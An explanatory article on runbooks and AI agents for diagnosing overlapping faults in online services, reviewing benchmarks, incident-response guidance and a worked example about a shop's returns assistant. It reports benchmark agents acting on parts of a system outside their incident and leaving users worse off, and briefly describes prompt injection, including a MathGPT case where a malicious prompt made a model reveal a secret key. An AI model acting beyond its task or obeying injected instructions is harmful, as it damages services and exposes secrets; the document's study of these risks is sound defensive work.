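The researchers tested StepFly on 80 past incidents using 15 guides, which experienced engineers had first revised for clarity. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, StepFly succeeded in 94 percent of runs. ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, succeeded in 71 percent with the same guides. Most of StepFly's advantage came from the flow chart, since it still succeeded in 92 percent of runs without the prepared queries. The queries mattered more with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, raising the success rate from 74 to 84 percent.

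Running independent steps in parallel cut diagnosis time by about half on average for the seven guides that allowed it, with savings ranging from 33 to about 70 percent. Mao and colleagues also report that the prototype has reduced the median time to mitigate real incidents by about 34 percent, but they do not explain how they made that comparison.

A run counted as a success if the agent followed the steps and reached the conclusion that a human had recorded for that incident. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can follow a guide, but not of whether the guide was enough. If an incident had a second cause that nobody recorded, a run that also missed it could still count as a success. The researchers report no test case with more than one fault.

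### Runbooks written from past incidents

Agents can also help write the guides. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts them from comments engineers left while resolving earlier incidents. Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 guides, and the most common complaint about them is missing information.

FixItFlow selects resolved incidents with at least six comments from engineers, then removes automated messages and very short remarks. A language model summarises each incident, groups similar ones and writes a guide with sections on symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation. Every command in the guide must match, character for character, one that an engineer wrote. If nobody recorded the command for a restart, the guide can mention the restart but must not supply a command.

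This rule protects against invented commands but not against mistaken diagnoses. The shop's engineers who rolled back their model just before a stale answer expired could have accurately recorded a repair that did nothing, and FixItFlow would copy it into a guide. Grouping similar incidents could also combine two faults that produced the same complaint. When there is too much text, the system prioritizes shorter comments to cover more incidents, so it may drop the long comment that explained why there were two causes.

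Of the 26 engineers who evaluated the generated guides, about 62 percent rated them positively for clarity, 42 percent for factual accuracy and 19 percent overall. Thirteen answered whether they would adopt a guide after minor edits, and three apparently said yes, based on the average of 0.23. Unnikrishnan and colleagues report that engineers mitigated incidents 2.3 times faster when a guide was available, but that result covers incidents linked to guides in general, so it does not show that generated guides have the same effect. The researchers report no test with several faults.

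*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) studies an agent that proposes changes to existing runbooks. The agent was deployed for 17 weeks with a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services, who handled 232 tickets. For the first eight weeks, it commented on each new ticket with a likely cause and recommended actions. For the next nine, it also reviewed each closed ticket, compared its first answer with what the engineers had done, and suggested changes to the runbook. A person decided whether to make them.

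The researchers report that tickets took less time to resolve, but their tables support this only for part of the study. These averages and rates come from adding up their weekly figures:

| | First phase | Second phase, with runbook reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time to resolve an automatic alert | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
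| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

Engineers made fewer runbook changes per ticket after the agent began suggesting them, but the suggestions may not be the cause. The team had twice as many tickets in the second phase, which left less time for documentation, and the runbook may have needed fewer changes by then. The study cannot separate these effects because it had no similar team without an agent for comparison.

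Human reviewers caught mistakes, including a recommendation to check a log file that did not exist in that part of the system. A misleading failure would be harder for them to catch, because the agent treats any difference between its first answer and the recorded resolution as a gap in the runbook. If the system happened to recover after the wrong repair and engineers closed the ticket, the agent would recommend adding that repair to the runbook.

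The agent's reply also had only one root-cause heading, with a single confidence rating, and D'Antonio and Xie do not analyse any incidents with several faults. They advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because it may use an earlier mistake to justify the next one. A runbook that the agent helped write could lead to the same problem if reviewers miss an error in it.

### Tests with one fault and with many

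Researchers have built benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, to measure how well agents diagnose faults in online services. OpenRCA gives agents fixed records of past failures. In AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym, an agent can inspect and change a running system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test as one that gives the agent a clean system with one fault and ends when the agent answers. In SREGym, the best agents diagnosed up to 72.6 percent of problems and mitigated up to 78.5 percent.

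Tian and colleagues designed SRE-Marathon to test agents on overlapping faults. It runs two online shops and a train-ticket service, all demonstration applications with simulated customers. About 60 faults begin over an hour, with around six active at a time on average and as many as 11. They include faulty code, wrong settings and broken network connections. Each lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. The agent runs every two minutes, with access to all the alerts so far and its own notes.

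Depending on the application, between 39 and 76 percent of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. The agent has to group the alerts into incidents, find the cause of each and repair it.

For each fault, the agent can earn three equal parts of credit, which it must earn in order. The first is for reporting an incident that contains at least one of the fault's alerts, the second is for naming exactly the right service and the faulty component, and the third is for a repair that lasts. The score is the average over all faults on a scale from 0 to 100, and the benchmark halves it if the agent attempts a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords.

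Each reported incident can count for only one fault. The researchers' worked example has four faults. The agent handles the first completely and earns full credit. It combines the alerts from the second and third into one incident and gives the wrong cause, so it earns one-third credit for one of those faults and none for the other. It misses the fourth, so the score is 100 × (1 + ⅓) ÷ 4, or 33.3.

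The researchers tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. These are some of the results with Kimi K2.5, one of those models, along with a runbook that uses no AI:

| Method | How it works | Faults matched to an incident | Cause found | Repaired | Harm to users, compared with no action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group the alerts, then a model plans the repairs | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
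| Runbook | A fixed table gives one action for each type of alert | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT | An agent that keeps a record of open incidents | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | A model chooses each check and action | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 87% | 25.4 |
| RAG | A model groups the alerts and plans the repairs | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 151% | 23.5 |

The comparison between Keep-agent and RAG is the most useful one for compound failures. Both give the model the same kind of prompt and readings, but Keep-agent first groups alerts by the part of the system listed in each alert. Keep-agent also scored higher with the second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 31.3 against RAG's 8.2. This suggests that the models had trouble separating the symptoms of different faults, and that simple rules helped. However, the rules don't separate two faults in the same part of the system, because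 Keep-agent adds the second fault to the first one's incident.

The fixed runbook came second overall even though it matched each type of alert to an action, much as an event-based procedure does. It rolled back a release when errors rose and restarted a component when it failed. Users still experienced 11 percent more harm than in the run without an agent. Small differences in this measure may be due to chance, since ORBIT apparently took no actions, yet its users experienced 7 percent less harm than in the run without an agent.

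### What the benchmarks can detect

The gap between SRE-Marathon's low repair rates and SREGym's 78.5 percent does not measure the effect of overlapping faults, because the two benchmarks use different faults, agents and models, and SRE-Marathon also allows little time. When an agent did repair a fault, the median time ranged from about 7 to 13 minutes across methods, so many faults would have ended before a repair could take effect. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two changes to its settings that did not help. It began the correct rollback only about two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late. In that case, the agent needed a better choice of repair or more time, not a better diagnosis.

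ReAct provides a closer comparison because Tian and colleagues also tested it on shorter runs with fewer faults:

| Faults in the run | Score | Faults handled completely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.9 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 34.8 | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 25.4 | 0% |

The decline is consistent with overlapping faults making the work harder, but the shorter runs also used different equipment, fault sequences and intervals between the agent's turns. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the number of faults. They also kept the cost below $8 a run, and more capable models might do better.

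A benchmark with one fault in each test cannot show whether an agent would stop too early in a compound failure, because there is no second fault to miss. It can still test agents on some misleading failures, if the fault produces symptoms that usually have another cause. Adding a second fault helps only if the answer key lists both. Otherwise, an agent that stopped after finding the listed fault would get full credit, while one that found both could lose marks for the extra answer.

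SRE-Marathon can detect missed faults because its answer key lists every fault and gives no extra credit for combining two into one incident. It is less useful for detecting when an agent splits one fault into three, because reporting nonexistent faults does not lower the score. Engineers would still have to investigate all three reports.

The benchmark also does not identify which faults masked others. Its developers checked that each fault produced visible symptoms on its own, but they warn that other active faults may hide it. A missed fault could therefore mean the agent misread the evidence or had little evidence to read. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run two faults separately and then together, with the same agent and time limit.

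### An early program that allowed for several faults

Computer programs that diagnose several faults at once are much older than language models. Woods, Roth and Pople's *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (1987) describes a program of the same name (CES) that they built for the US nuclear regulator to predict how operators would decide what to do in an emergency. CES used an AI system that could consider several faults at once and had grown out of a medical diagnosis program.

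Every ten seconds, CES received 188 readings from a simulated nuclear plant and checked whether the factors it had already identified explained any changes. For example, if the pumps were adding less water than the plant was letting out, the water level should have fallen slowly. If it fell faster, CES looked for another cause.

In *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, Woods, Pople and Roth tested CES in 1990 on accidents for which they had records of human crews. In the simplest accident, a tube broke in a steam generator and reactor water leaked into it. Such a leak normally sets off a radiation alarm that clearly indicates a broken tube. Human crews took about a minute on average to diagnose the fault. CES detected the unexpected loss of water ten seconds after the break and identified the type of fault within two minutes, once the alarm came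 on.

In a harder version, a brief power failure disabled that alarm and the seals on the reactor's main pumps also leaked. Twenty seconds after the reactor shut down, CES detected that the water level was falling too fast, and ten seconds later it diagnosed a break in the reactor's cooling loop. Six experienced crews had faced a similar accident without the seal leak. Five took 5 to 11 minutes to recognise that this was not a normal shutdown, and the sixth took 20 minutes.

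CES was probably faster because it recalculated the expected change in the water level every ten seconds. A shutdown also lowers the level, so a crew that glanced at the gauge would have seen it moving in the expected direction. To notice the fault early, the crew would have had to work out how fast the level should be falling. CES also had far fewer possibilities to check, because its developers had mainly given it knowledge about leaks. They acknowledge that a more complete program would also have covered faults that change the reactor's temperature. Its speed therefore does not show that it would have outperformed crews in an unfamiliar accident.

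CES went on to find both the seal leak and the broken tube because its developers had specified that a seal leak has only a moderate effect on the water level. The level was falling faster than a seal leak alone would explain, so CES looked for a second leak. Without that limit, CES could have attributed the whole fall to the seal leak. Three crews of training instructors faced this version of the accident and identified the broken tube 13 to 18 minutes after the shutdown.

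The same kind of limit would help with the upstream correlation in StepFly's example. If an agent estimated how much of the drop the upstream service could cause, it would find that 8 of the 12 lost points were still unexplained. This estimate is harder to make for an AI service than for a reactor, because engineers rarely know how many wrong answers a given fault should produce.

### Letting agents act

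The main argument for letting agents make repairs is speed. D'Antonio and Xie's agent posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds, when an on-call engineer might still be logging in. If a faulty release is corrupting customers' records, repairing it sooner limits the damage. Agents can also make the right repair while other faults are active. In one SRE-Marathon run, Keep-agent rolled back a faulty release three minutes after it appeared, during four other faults, and the service recovered.

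Acting also produces evidence, and the simulations of doctors suggest that acting quickly can help responders keep a correct explanation long enough to test it. Engineers can limit the danger of acting by blocking the most harmful actions. SRE-Marathon blocked such actions, and no agent attempted one.

The same benchmark provides the clearest evidence for caution. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 35 percent of ReAct's actions affected parts of the system outside the incident it was meant to repair, and it repaired nothing. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine AI methods left users worse off than taking no action. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1 percent, so the danger depends on the model as well as the method. In a compound failure, an unnecessary restart or rollback can also hide the other faults.

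Agents can save time even when they aren't allowed to make repairs. StepFly's prototype only reads data, and engineers review its conclusions before they act. If its 34 percent reduction in mitigation time is accurate, a large part of the benefit comes from gathering evidence quickly. The current results support limiting agents to gathering evidence when several faults may be active. Automatic repair is easier to justify when the fault is familiar, its symptom is distinctive, and engineers can easily undo the repair.

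An agent that only gathers evidence can still mislead people. StepFly's example guide can end by transferring the incident to another team, which may leave nobody looking for a second fault in the original service. An agent that names a single cause within a minute also gives engineers an explanation before they have looked at the readings, and people tend to keep the first explanation they get. D'Antonio and Xie observed that engineers reached similar solutions when the agent gave them the same suggestions, and counted this consistency as a benefit. In a misleading failure, however, the same suggestions could lead every engineer on the team to the same wrong repair.

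## How to design an AI runbook for compound failures

A runbook that leads to a single named cause can produce the wrong repair, whether an engineer or an agent follows it. To write a better one, teams can start with published guidance on AI incidents. Most of it comes from security organisations, so it covers attacks more thoroughly than accidents such as a bad prompt release.

### What published guidance prescribes

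*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's revised guidance, SP 800-61 Revision 3, for computer systems of every kind. It describes what an organisation should achieve before, during and after an incident, but leaves out detailed instructions because methods change too often and vary too much between organisations. Since nobody can write a procedure for every situation, it suggests writing them for the most common types of incident and for important jobs that may become urgent in an emergency, such as redeploying the system that checks users' logins. The login procedure would be useful whatever had gone wrong, much like a function-restoring step.

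Several recommendations in this guidance suit compound failures. Responders should work out the order of events, look for "root causes" in the plural, and check that a repair was adequate before putting the system back online. They should also search beyond the machines they know an attacker has reached, because the incident may otherwise continue unnoticed elsewhere. But the guidance also has responders sort incidents by type, such as ransomware or a data breach, and a team that settles on one type may stop looking for others. Its definition of an incident centres on security threats and policy violations, so it may not cover a case where an authorised engineer releases a bad prompt.

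The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework covers declining accuracy and harmful answers as well as attacks. Its playbook template begins with a description of the specific incident that the playbook addresses, followed by detection, severity, containment, recovery and communication. Responders therefore have to recognise the incident before they can choose the playbook, as operators did with event-based procedures.

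One of the coalition's sample playbooks covers prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. The playbook branches according to where the instructions came from. Responders suspend the session if they came from the user, filter the documents if they came from a retrieved document, and take the agent offline if they came from an agent's configuration. Every branch then ends with an alert and a log entry. If an attacker had planted instructions in both a document and an agent's configuration, responders would deal with only one of them, and no later step has them check whether the attack has stopped.

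The coalition writes its samples in the style of CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks. CACAO also has steps that run actions in parallel, repeat an action while a condition holds, or start another playbook. A writer could use these steps to check all three sources and repeat the check after containment.

A panel of experts wrote the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for OWASP, a software security organisation. The guide is meant for security staff who may know little about generative AI. It defines an AI incident broadly enough to include harmful behaviour with no attacker, and one of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a policy on bereavement fares.

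Two weaknesses also combined to cause harm in MathGPT, a prototype that solved maths problems by running Python code written by a model. Researchers found that a malicious prompt could make it print a secret key. The attack worked because the model followed the prompt and the program ran the model's code without enough isolation. Blocking that prompt would not have stopped the program from running other harmful code.

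OWASP also lists warning signs for each part of an AI system, with separate lists for attacks on the AI and ordinary break-ins. A model file that no longer matches the original appears in both lists, so responders who find one need more evidence to tell which occurred.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, August 2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, defines AI security incidents as attacks, but two of its recommendations work just as well for accidents. The first is to prepare a graduated set of restrictions for each AI system, so that teams can cut an agent off from one data source within minutes without shutting down the whole service. The second is to rerun a standing set of tests after every repair, because a change to a prompt or filter can affect behaviour that seems unrelated.

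OWASP's severity scale rates five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest rating. Responders can apply it before they know the cause, which helps in a compound failure. But it scores moderate harm of all five kinds the same as moderate harm of one kind.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to classify a report as "one (or more)" of five types, including data exposure and misuse of an agent's tools, and lists containment measures for each. A team that suspected two types could apply both sets of measures. This guidance allows for several problems at once more explicitly than the coalition's template does, but responders still have to recognise each one.

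### A bad prompt and a cache fault

Suppose a shop's assistant answers questions about returns and can issue refunds. It saves common answers in a cache, filed by question and product category. At 9:00, an engineer changes the cache settings and accidentally removes the product category. A customer who asks "Can I send this back?" about a mattress may now get the answer saved for shoes. A filter catches most of these mistakes by rejecting any saved answer that names the wrong product.

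At 11:00, another team releases a new prompt to make answers shorter. The prompt leaves out the rule for sale items, so the assistant starts promising returns that the shop does not accept. It also leaves out the instruction to name the product in every answer, so the filter now has no name to check and many more answers about the wrong product get through.

By 11:30, complaints are rising fast. Under the shop's old runbook, engineers would roll back the latest release. New answers would follow the sale rule again, and complaints would fall. But the cache would still mix up products and hold the bad answers saved since 11:00.

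The runbook below is a proposal for incidents like this one. Some steps have support from observed incidents or simulations, mostly in other fields, while others rest on reasoning alone. The sequence as a whole is untested.

| Step | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect essential functions | Customers lose some features | **Some evidence:** nuclear simulations and the Hugging Face response |
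| 2. Save evidence before changing what it records | A few minutes, storage and a risk to privacy | **Some evidence:** a nuclear crew and two AI companies found the cause in saved records |
| 3. List recent changes and active workarounds | Several teams have to supply information | **Some evidence:** Anthropic's 2025 incident |
| 4. Write at least two explanations and what each predicts | A delay before the repair | **Mostly reasoning:** naming alternatives did not by itself help the anaesthetists |
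| 5. Run a discriminating test | More delay, and the result may be unclear | **Some evidence:** nuclear crews that closed a backup valve stopped the leak |
| 6. After every fix, list residual symptoms | Repeated checks, some of which find nothing | **Some evidence:** multiple diagnoses were more common among patients with unexplained symptoms |
| 7. Close the incident only when none remain | Incidents stay open longer | **Reasoning alone** |
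| At any point: leave the runbook if a trigger occurs | The team may abandon a repair that would have worked | **Mostly reasoning:** based on problems in nuclear simulations |
| At any point: bring in a fresh reviewer | Another engineer's time | **Some evidence:** observed teams, with no comparison group |

### Limiting harm and saving evidence

The on-call engineer first turns off automatic refunds and has the assistant answer questions about returns with a link to the official policy. This stops the shop from paying refunds it does not owe and making promises it will not keep while the cause is still unknown. Nuclear operators likewise monitor safety functions so that they can protect what matters most before they have a diagnosis. The restrictions also make customers with valid claims wait for staff, possibly over a trivial problem, so the engineer should choose ones that are easy to lift.

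The next step is to copy the live prompt, the settings, the cache and a sample of complete answers, with a record of where each answer came from. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre prioritizes stopping ongoing harm. These conflict only when stopping the harm would destroy evidence. Turning off refunds doesn't change the prompt or cache, so it can come first. Emptying the cache would erase the answers that reveal the mix-up, so the engineer should copy them before emptying it. If an agent were deleting customers' records, though, the engineer should stop it at once, even if some evidence may be lost.

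Investigators need copies of the original answers because the model may not produce them again. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that investigators therefore have to rely mainly on logs. They also recommend linking each request's records across components. In the shop's case, investigators could use those links to tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or the cache.

Saved conversations often contain personal information. Where storing them in full is too risky, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests removing the sensitive parts, or keeping only a hash (a short code computed from the text) and details such as the time and the model. A hash can show whether two prompts are identical, but the shop couldn't use it to read what the assistant promised, so it would need the text itself, with names and addresses removed.

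### Changes and workarounds

The team then lists everything that changed recently. Suppose the list includes the changes to the cache settings and the prompt, along with a harmless update to the logging system at 10:00. Each entry should give the time of the change, the customers affected and how to undo it. After its 2025 incident, Anthropic acknowledged that it had lacked a clear way to connect users' complaints with each of its recent changes. With a list, the investigators would have seen the load-balancing change, although the list would not have proved which change was responsible.

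The list of changes should begin well before the first complaint, because AI systems can give wrong answers for days before anyone notices. Collecting the changes by hand could take a long time when several teams keep their own records. If deployment tools automatically add each change to a shared log, the on-call engineer only has to read the log.

Active workarounds and safeguards belong on the same list because they can hide faults, as Anthropic's December 2024 workaround did. For each one, the team should record what it catches, what it depends on and what might happen without it. From the filter's entry, the shop's engineers would see that it depends on product names, which the new prompt no longer asks for. Without that entry, they could easily treat the prompt and the cache as unrelated.

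Nelson and colleagues suggest that responders consider how long a containment measure should last. Their examples include an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours and a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks. A deadline makes people less likely to forget the workaround. But removing it can expose another fault, so engineers should test the system without it before removing it from the live service.

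### Comparing explanations

The team now writes down at least two explanations and what each predicts. One explanation should involve two faults. In this example, the table also shows what the team would expect if it reran the same questions with the current prompt but without the cache.

| Explanation | When wrong answers began | Questions affected | New answers without the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
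| Bad prompt only | After 11:00 | Mostly about sale items | Still wrong |
| Cache fault only | After 9:00 | Similar questions about different products | Correct |
| Both | A few after 9:00, many more after 11:00 | Both groups | Wrong for sale items, correct for the rest |

Writing the predictions first makes it harder for the team to reinterpret an awkward result. It also shows which tests are worth running. Checking whether complaints rose after 11:00 would not help much, because two of the three explanations predict that they did. Bypassing the cache is a better test because each explanation predicts a different result. It is also safe, since the team can run it on a separate copy of the assistant.

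Suppose the engineers take 50 questions that received wrong answers and ask each one five times without the cache. For 28 questions, most of the new answers are still wrong, and nearly all of these concern sale items. For the other 22, all five answers are correct. The team expected this pattern if both faults were present.

A mixed result could also come from a bad prompt that produces wrong answers only some of the time. Repeating each question helps rule this out. If the prompt made the assistant answer a question wrongly half the time, the assistant would answer it correctly five times in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The saved records are a further check because they show whether the original answers to those 22 questions came from the cache and were written for other products.

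The test might take ten minutes, and the faults remain active during that time. With refunds off and the official policy in place, the delay does little harm. Without those protections, the engineers might have to roll back the prompt first and test afterwards. If answers are still wrong with the old prompt and no cache, the cause is not on the list and the team needs a new explanation.

### Checking what remains

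Before each repair, the team writes down what a full recovery would look like and when it should appear. A partial recovery is weak evidence of a second fault if complaints normally linger after a correct repair, as in the earlier example with invented probabilities. In this incident, the engineers expect new answers about sale items to be correct as soon as the old prompt reaches every server, but answers saved since 11:00 will remain wrong until someone deletes them.

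Suppose the engineers roll back the prompt and delete those saved answers. By 12:15, the assistant handles sale items correctly, but some customers still get answers about the wrong product. The prompt cannot have caused these wrong answers, so they are residual symptoms. The engineers restore the old cache settings, clear the remaining mixed-up answers and rerun the standing tests. They can do this safely because they kept a copy of the cache.

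The list of residual symptoms should account for the responders' own actions. Refunds have been slower since 11:35, but this is expected because the responders are sending them to staff. If the assistant has also started answering some French customers in English, and no known fault or action explains this, the incident stays open.

Nelson and colleagues recommend using set criteria to decide when recovery is over. For the shop, every symptom should be explained and the pass rate should be back to its usual level. That level need not be 100 percent, because the assistant makes some mistakes even when nothing is broken. Staff can restore features gradually, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests, and leave automatic refunds until last because mistakes there cost the most.

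A strict closing rule may keep an incident open for days because of a minor symptom. The team can lower the incident's severity and stop calling people at night, but someone should remain responsible for it. If the team closes it early, a later team may assume the problem was solved and copy the incomplete repair.

### When to leave the runbook

The on-call engineer should stop following the current procedure if any of these happens:

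- An essential function starts to fail.
- A repair has reached every server but has not had the expected effect by the agreed time.
- A new symptom appears that the suspected fault would not produce.
- The instructions lead back to an earlier step, and nothing has changed since.
- The next step would undo a repair that is working.

If an essential function is failing, the engineer returns to step 1 and restores it. Otherwise, the engineer returns to the list of explanations and checks how the latest evidence changes it. The last two triggers come from the simulated nuclear emergencies, where crews faced both problems.

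The team should base the agreed time on its records of how long similar repairs took, so that it doesn't abandon a good repair too early. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to keep checking all open incidents so that they can quickly spot any that need a different strategy. An incident lead can do this more easily than an engineer who is busy running a command.

The runbook should also have clear triggers for bringing in someone who has not worked on the incident, such as two failed repairs, 30 minutes without ruling out any explanation, or a plan to do something irreversible. These numbers are judgements that each team should adjust. The reviewer reads the symptoms and the record of actions before hearing the team's explanation. A review might take 15 minutes of two people's time, and at night it means waking someone up, so it would be excessive for every incident.

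### Undoing everything or one change at a time

Suppose the shop's assistant completes 90 percent of tasks correctly with neither fault, 84 percent with the bad prompt alone, 86 percent with the cache fault alone and 72 percent with both. Customers bring 1,000 tasks an hour, and each round of rollbacks takes half an hour to complete and check. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nothing improves until that half hour ends and that the team has not restricted the assistant.

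| What the team undoes | Time to full recovery | Failures above the usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 30 minutes | 90 |
| Prompt, then cache settings | 60 minutes | 110 |
| Cache settings, then prompt | 60 minutes | 120 |
| Logging update, then prompt, then cache settings | 90 minutes | 200 |

Undoing all the changes at once is fastest, but undoing them one at a time causes only 20 or 30 more failures if the team starts with a harmful one. The larger danger is undoing harmless changes first, because each one adds another 90 failures and there may be many of them after several days of unnoticed trouble.

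Another advantage of restoring the whole earlier version is that its parts have already run together. Undoing one change at a time can create an untested combination, such as an old model with a prompt written for a new one. A complete rollback also works before anyone knows how the changes interact, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

But a complete rollback can remove something the service needs. One of the recent changes might have closed a security hole or converted customer records to a format that the old software cannot read. In the shop's case, undoing the logging update might stop the system from recording where each answer came from. A complete rollback also leaves the team without evidence about which change did the harm, so the team may release the same fault again.

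Undoing the changes one at a time provides some of that evidence, but the results are easy to misread. If the team undoes the prompt change first, the pass rate rises by 14 points, from 72 to 86 percent. If it undoes the cache settings first, the rate rises by 12 points, to 84 percent. These gains add up to 26 points, but the total loss was only 18. The two faults interact, and undoing either one first removes the extra harm they do together, so both gains include it.

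A team with many suspected changes might undo half of them at a time. If one of eight changes is at fault, this finds it in three rounds. But if each half contains a fault, undoing either one brings only a partial recovery, and the team may rule out the other half even though it also contains a fault.

In most incidents, the team should save the evidence, undo all the recent changes that are safe to reverse, and find out later which ones were harmful. The team should undo changes one at a time when they are hard to reverse or when some of them protect the service. This advice rests on reasoning and the invented figures, not on a comparison of real incidents.

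### A test with four versions

The shop's team would not know the four pass rates during the incident, but it could measure them with a four-arm test. Each arm is a version of the assistant that gets 1,000 tasks based on saved questions. Change A is the new prompt, and change B is the new cache setting.

| Version | Tasks passed | Tasks failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 900 | 100 | 90% |
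| A only | 840 | 160 | 84% |
| B only | 860 | 140 | 86% |
| Both changes | 720 | 280 | 72% |

A alone lowers the pass rate by 6 points, and B alone lowers it by 4. If their effects were separate, both together would lower it by 10 points, to 80 percent. The measured rate is 72 percent. The interaction is the difference between them:

72 − 84 − 86 + 90 = −8 points

Some of this difference could be due to chance. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the team repeated the test with new tasks. It is √(Σ p(1 − p)/n) for four independent sets of n tasks each, with pass rates p, which is here √((0.0900 + 0.1344 + 0.1204 + 0.2016)/1,000), or about 2.3 points. A 95 percent confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −12.6 to −3.4 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

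The test needs many tasks per version. With only 100, the standard error would be about 7.4 points, and an interaction of −8 would be hard to distinguish from none. Giving all four versions the same tasks would usually make the estimate more precise, but the team would then need a formula that accounts for the matching.

Whether the two changes interact also depends on the scale. The calculation above assumes that separate effects add up in percentage points. Statisticians often compare odds instead, here the number of passes per failure. The odds are 9 with neither change, 5.25 with A and about 6.14 with B. If each change reduced the odds by a fixed proportion, both together would give odds of about 3.58, or a pass rate of 78 percent. The measured 72 percent is still lower, but the difference on this scale is only about 1.9 standard errors, weaker evidence of an interaction. Percentage points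 are more useful for the shop's decision because they show how many extra customers get a wrong answer.

The test shows that A and B do extra harm together, but not why. The team suspects that the filter failed because answers no longer named the product. To check this, it could restore only the instruction to name the product in the new prompt and rerun the version with both changes. If the explanation is right, the pass rate should rise to about 80 percent, because the missing sale rule and the cache fault would still each lower it.

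After its 2026 incident, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's main prompt and continue removing lines to measure the effect of each. Removing one line at a time can show that a line is harmful in the current prompt. To learn whether the harm depends on another line, engineers would also have to test versions without that other line.

The number of versions to test doubles with each suspected change. Three changes need eight versions, and eight changes need 256, so the test is practical only once the team has narrowed the list. To test the cache, the team must send the questions in an order that lets the assistant save and reuse answers as it did during the incident. The team should run the tasks on a test copy and not send real customers to a version it believes is harmful.

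If each task takes 30 seconds and the test system can run 50 at once, 4,000 tasks take 40 minutes, plus the time to grade the answers. The team should not wait for this test if serious harm is continuing and they have no other way to stop it. For example, if the assistant were still paying false refunds and nobody could turn them off, the engineers should undo both changes immediately. Once refunds are off and customers are getting the official policy, the team can leave the test until the service has recovered, but they must complete it before releasing either change again.

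### The cost to ordinary incidents

Most incidents have one fault and a familiar repair, so a longer runbook could do more harm than good. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 incidents, a playbook misled responders in five, and each of those five took 120 minutes instead of 60.

Suppose a new runbook brings the five incidents back down to 60 minutes each, which saves 300 minutes in all. If its extra steps lengthen each of the other 95 incidents by 15 minutes, they add 1,425 minutes in total, so the objection is right on these figures.

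The team can avoid most of that work by putting the usual repair on the first page. The engineer protects essential functions, starts an automatic copy of the evidence, and makes the repair that has worked before. The page also gives the expected result and how soon it should appear. If it appears on time and no symptoms remain, the engineer closes the incident without writing competing explanations or running further tests. Otherwise, the engineer turns to the longer procedure.

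Suppose this first page adds one minute to all 100 incidents, and ten single-fault incidents go on to the longer procedure unnecessarily, adding 15 minutes each. The total added time is 250 minutes, slightly less than the 300 saved. If 14 such incidents did so, the total would be 310 minutes and the team would lose time overall.

The benefit therefore depends on how often the triggers send engineers to the longer procedure when they do not need it. A rule that sends them there whenever any complaint remains after five minutes would probably do so after many correct repairs that were still taking effect. A team can set a better limit by checking how long complaints lasted after past repairs that worked. Time is also an incomplete measure of severity, because five minutes of false refunds may do more harm than an hour of slow answers. For a service whose failures do little harm and whose changes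 are easy to undo, the first page may be all the team needs.

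## How to test a runbook and train the people who use it

Before any real incident, a team can start testing on paper whether its runbook sends engineers to the longer procedure at the right times. Someone who knows both faults in a pair follows the runbook's steps and checks whether any path leads to both repairs. If every path ends after the first repair, the team should fix the runbook before anyone practises with it.

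Checking a runbook on paper can't show what people will do under pressure. Taylor (2014), in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, reports that analysts who predict operators' mistakes can struggle to foresee how an emergency will unfold. Taylor interviewed nine participants in a US study of such predictions, and all of them thought that visiting the plant or its simulator was the best way to learn about a scenario. The equivalent for software is fault injection, in which a team deliberately causes faults in a test system and watches how people respond.

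### Choosing pairs of faults

Suppose the runbook for the shop's assistant covers 12 known failures. They form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 ÷ 6 = 220 groups of three. If each exercise takes 90 minutes and needs three responders and two organisers, testing every pair would take 495 person-hours, and testing every group of three another 1,650. These totals leave out the order in which the faults appear, which matters because people tend to keep their first explanation.

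To choose which pairs of faults to test, engineers can list each fault's symptoms, the alerts and safeguards it affects, and its usual repair. Comparing these entries reveals three kinds of pair likely to cause trouble.

| Why the pair is difficult | Example | What the exercise tests |
|---|---|---|
| The faults share symptoms | An outdated document index and an outdated cache both produce last year's returns policy | Whether responders keep looking after they repair one of them |
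| One fault masks the other | A broken grader keeps showing a good score while a bad prompt spoils the answers | Whether responders check the monitor as well as the model |
| The repairs conflict | Emptying a faulty cache sends more questions to hardware that is already overloaded | Whether responders consider the second fault before acting on the first |

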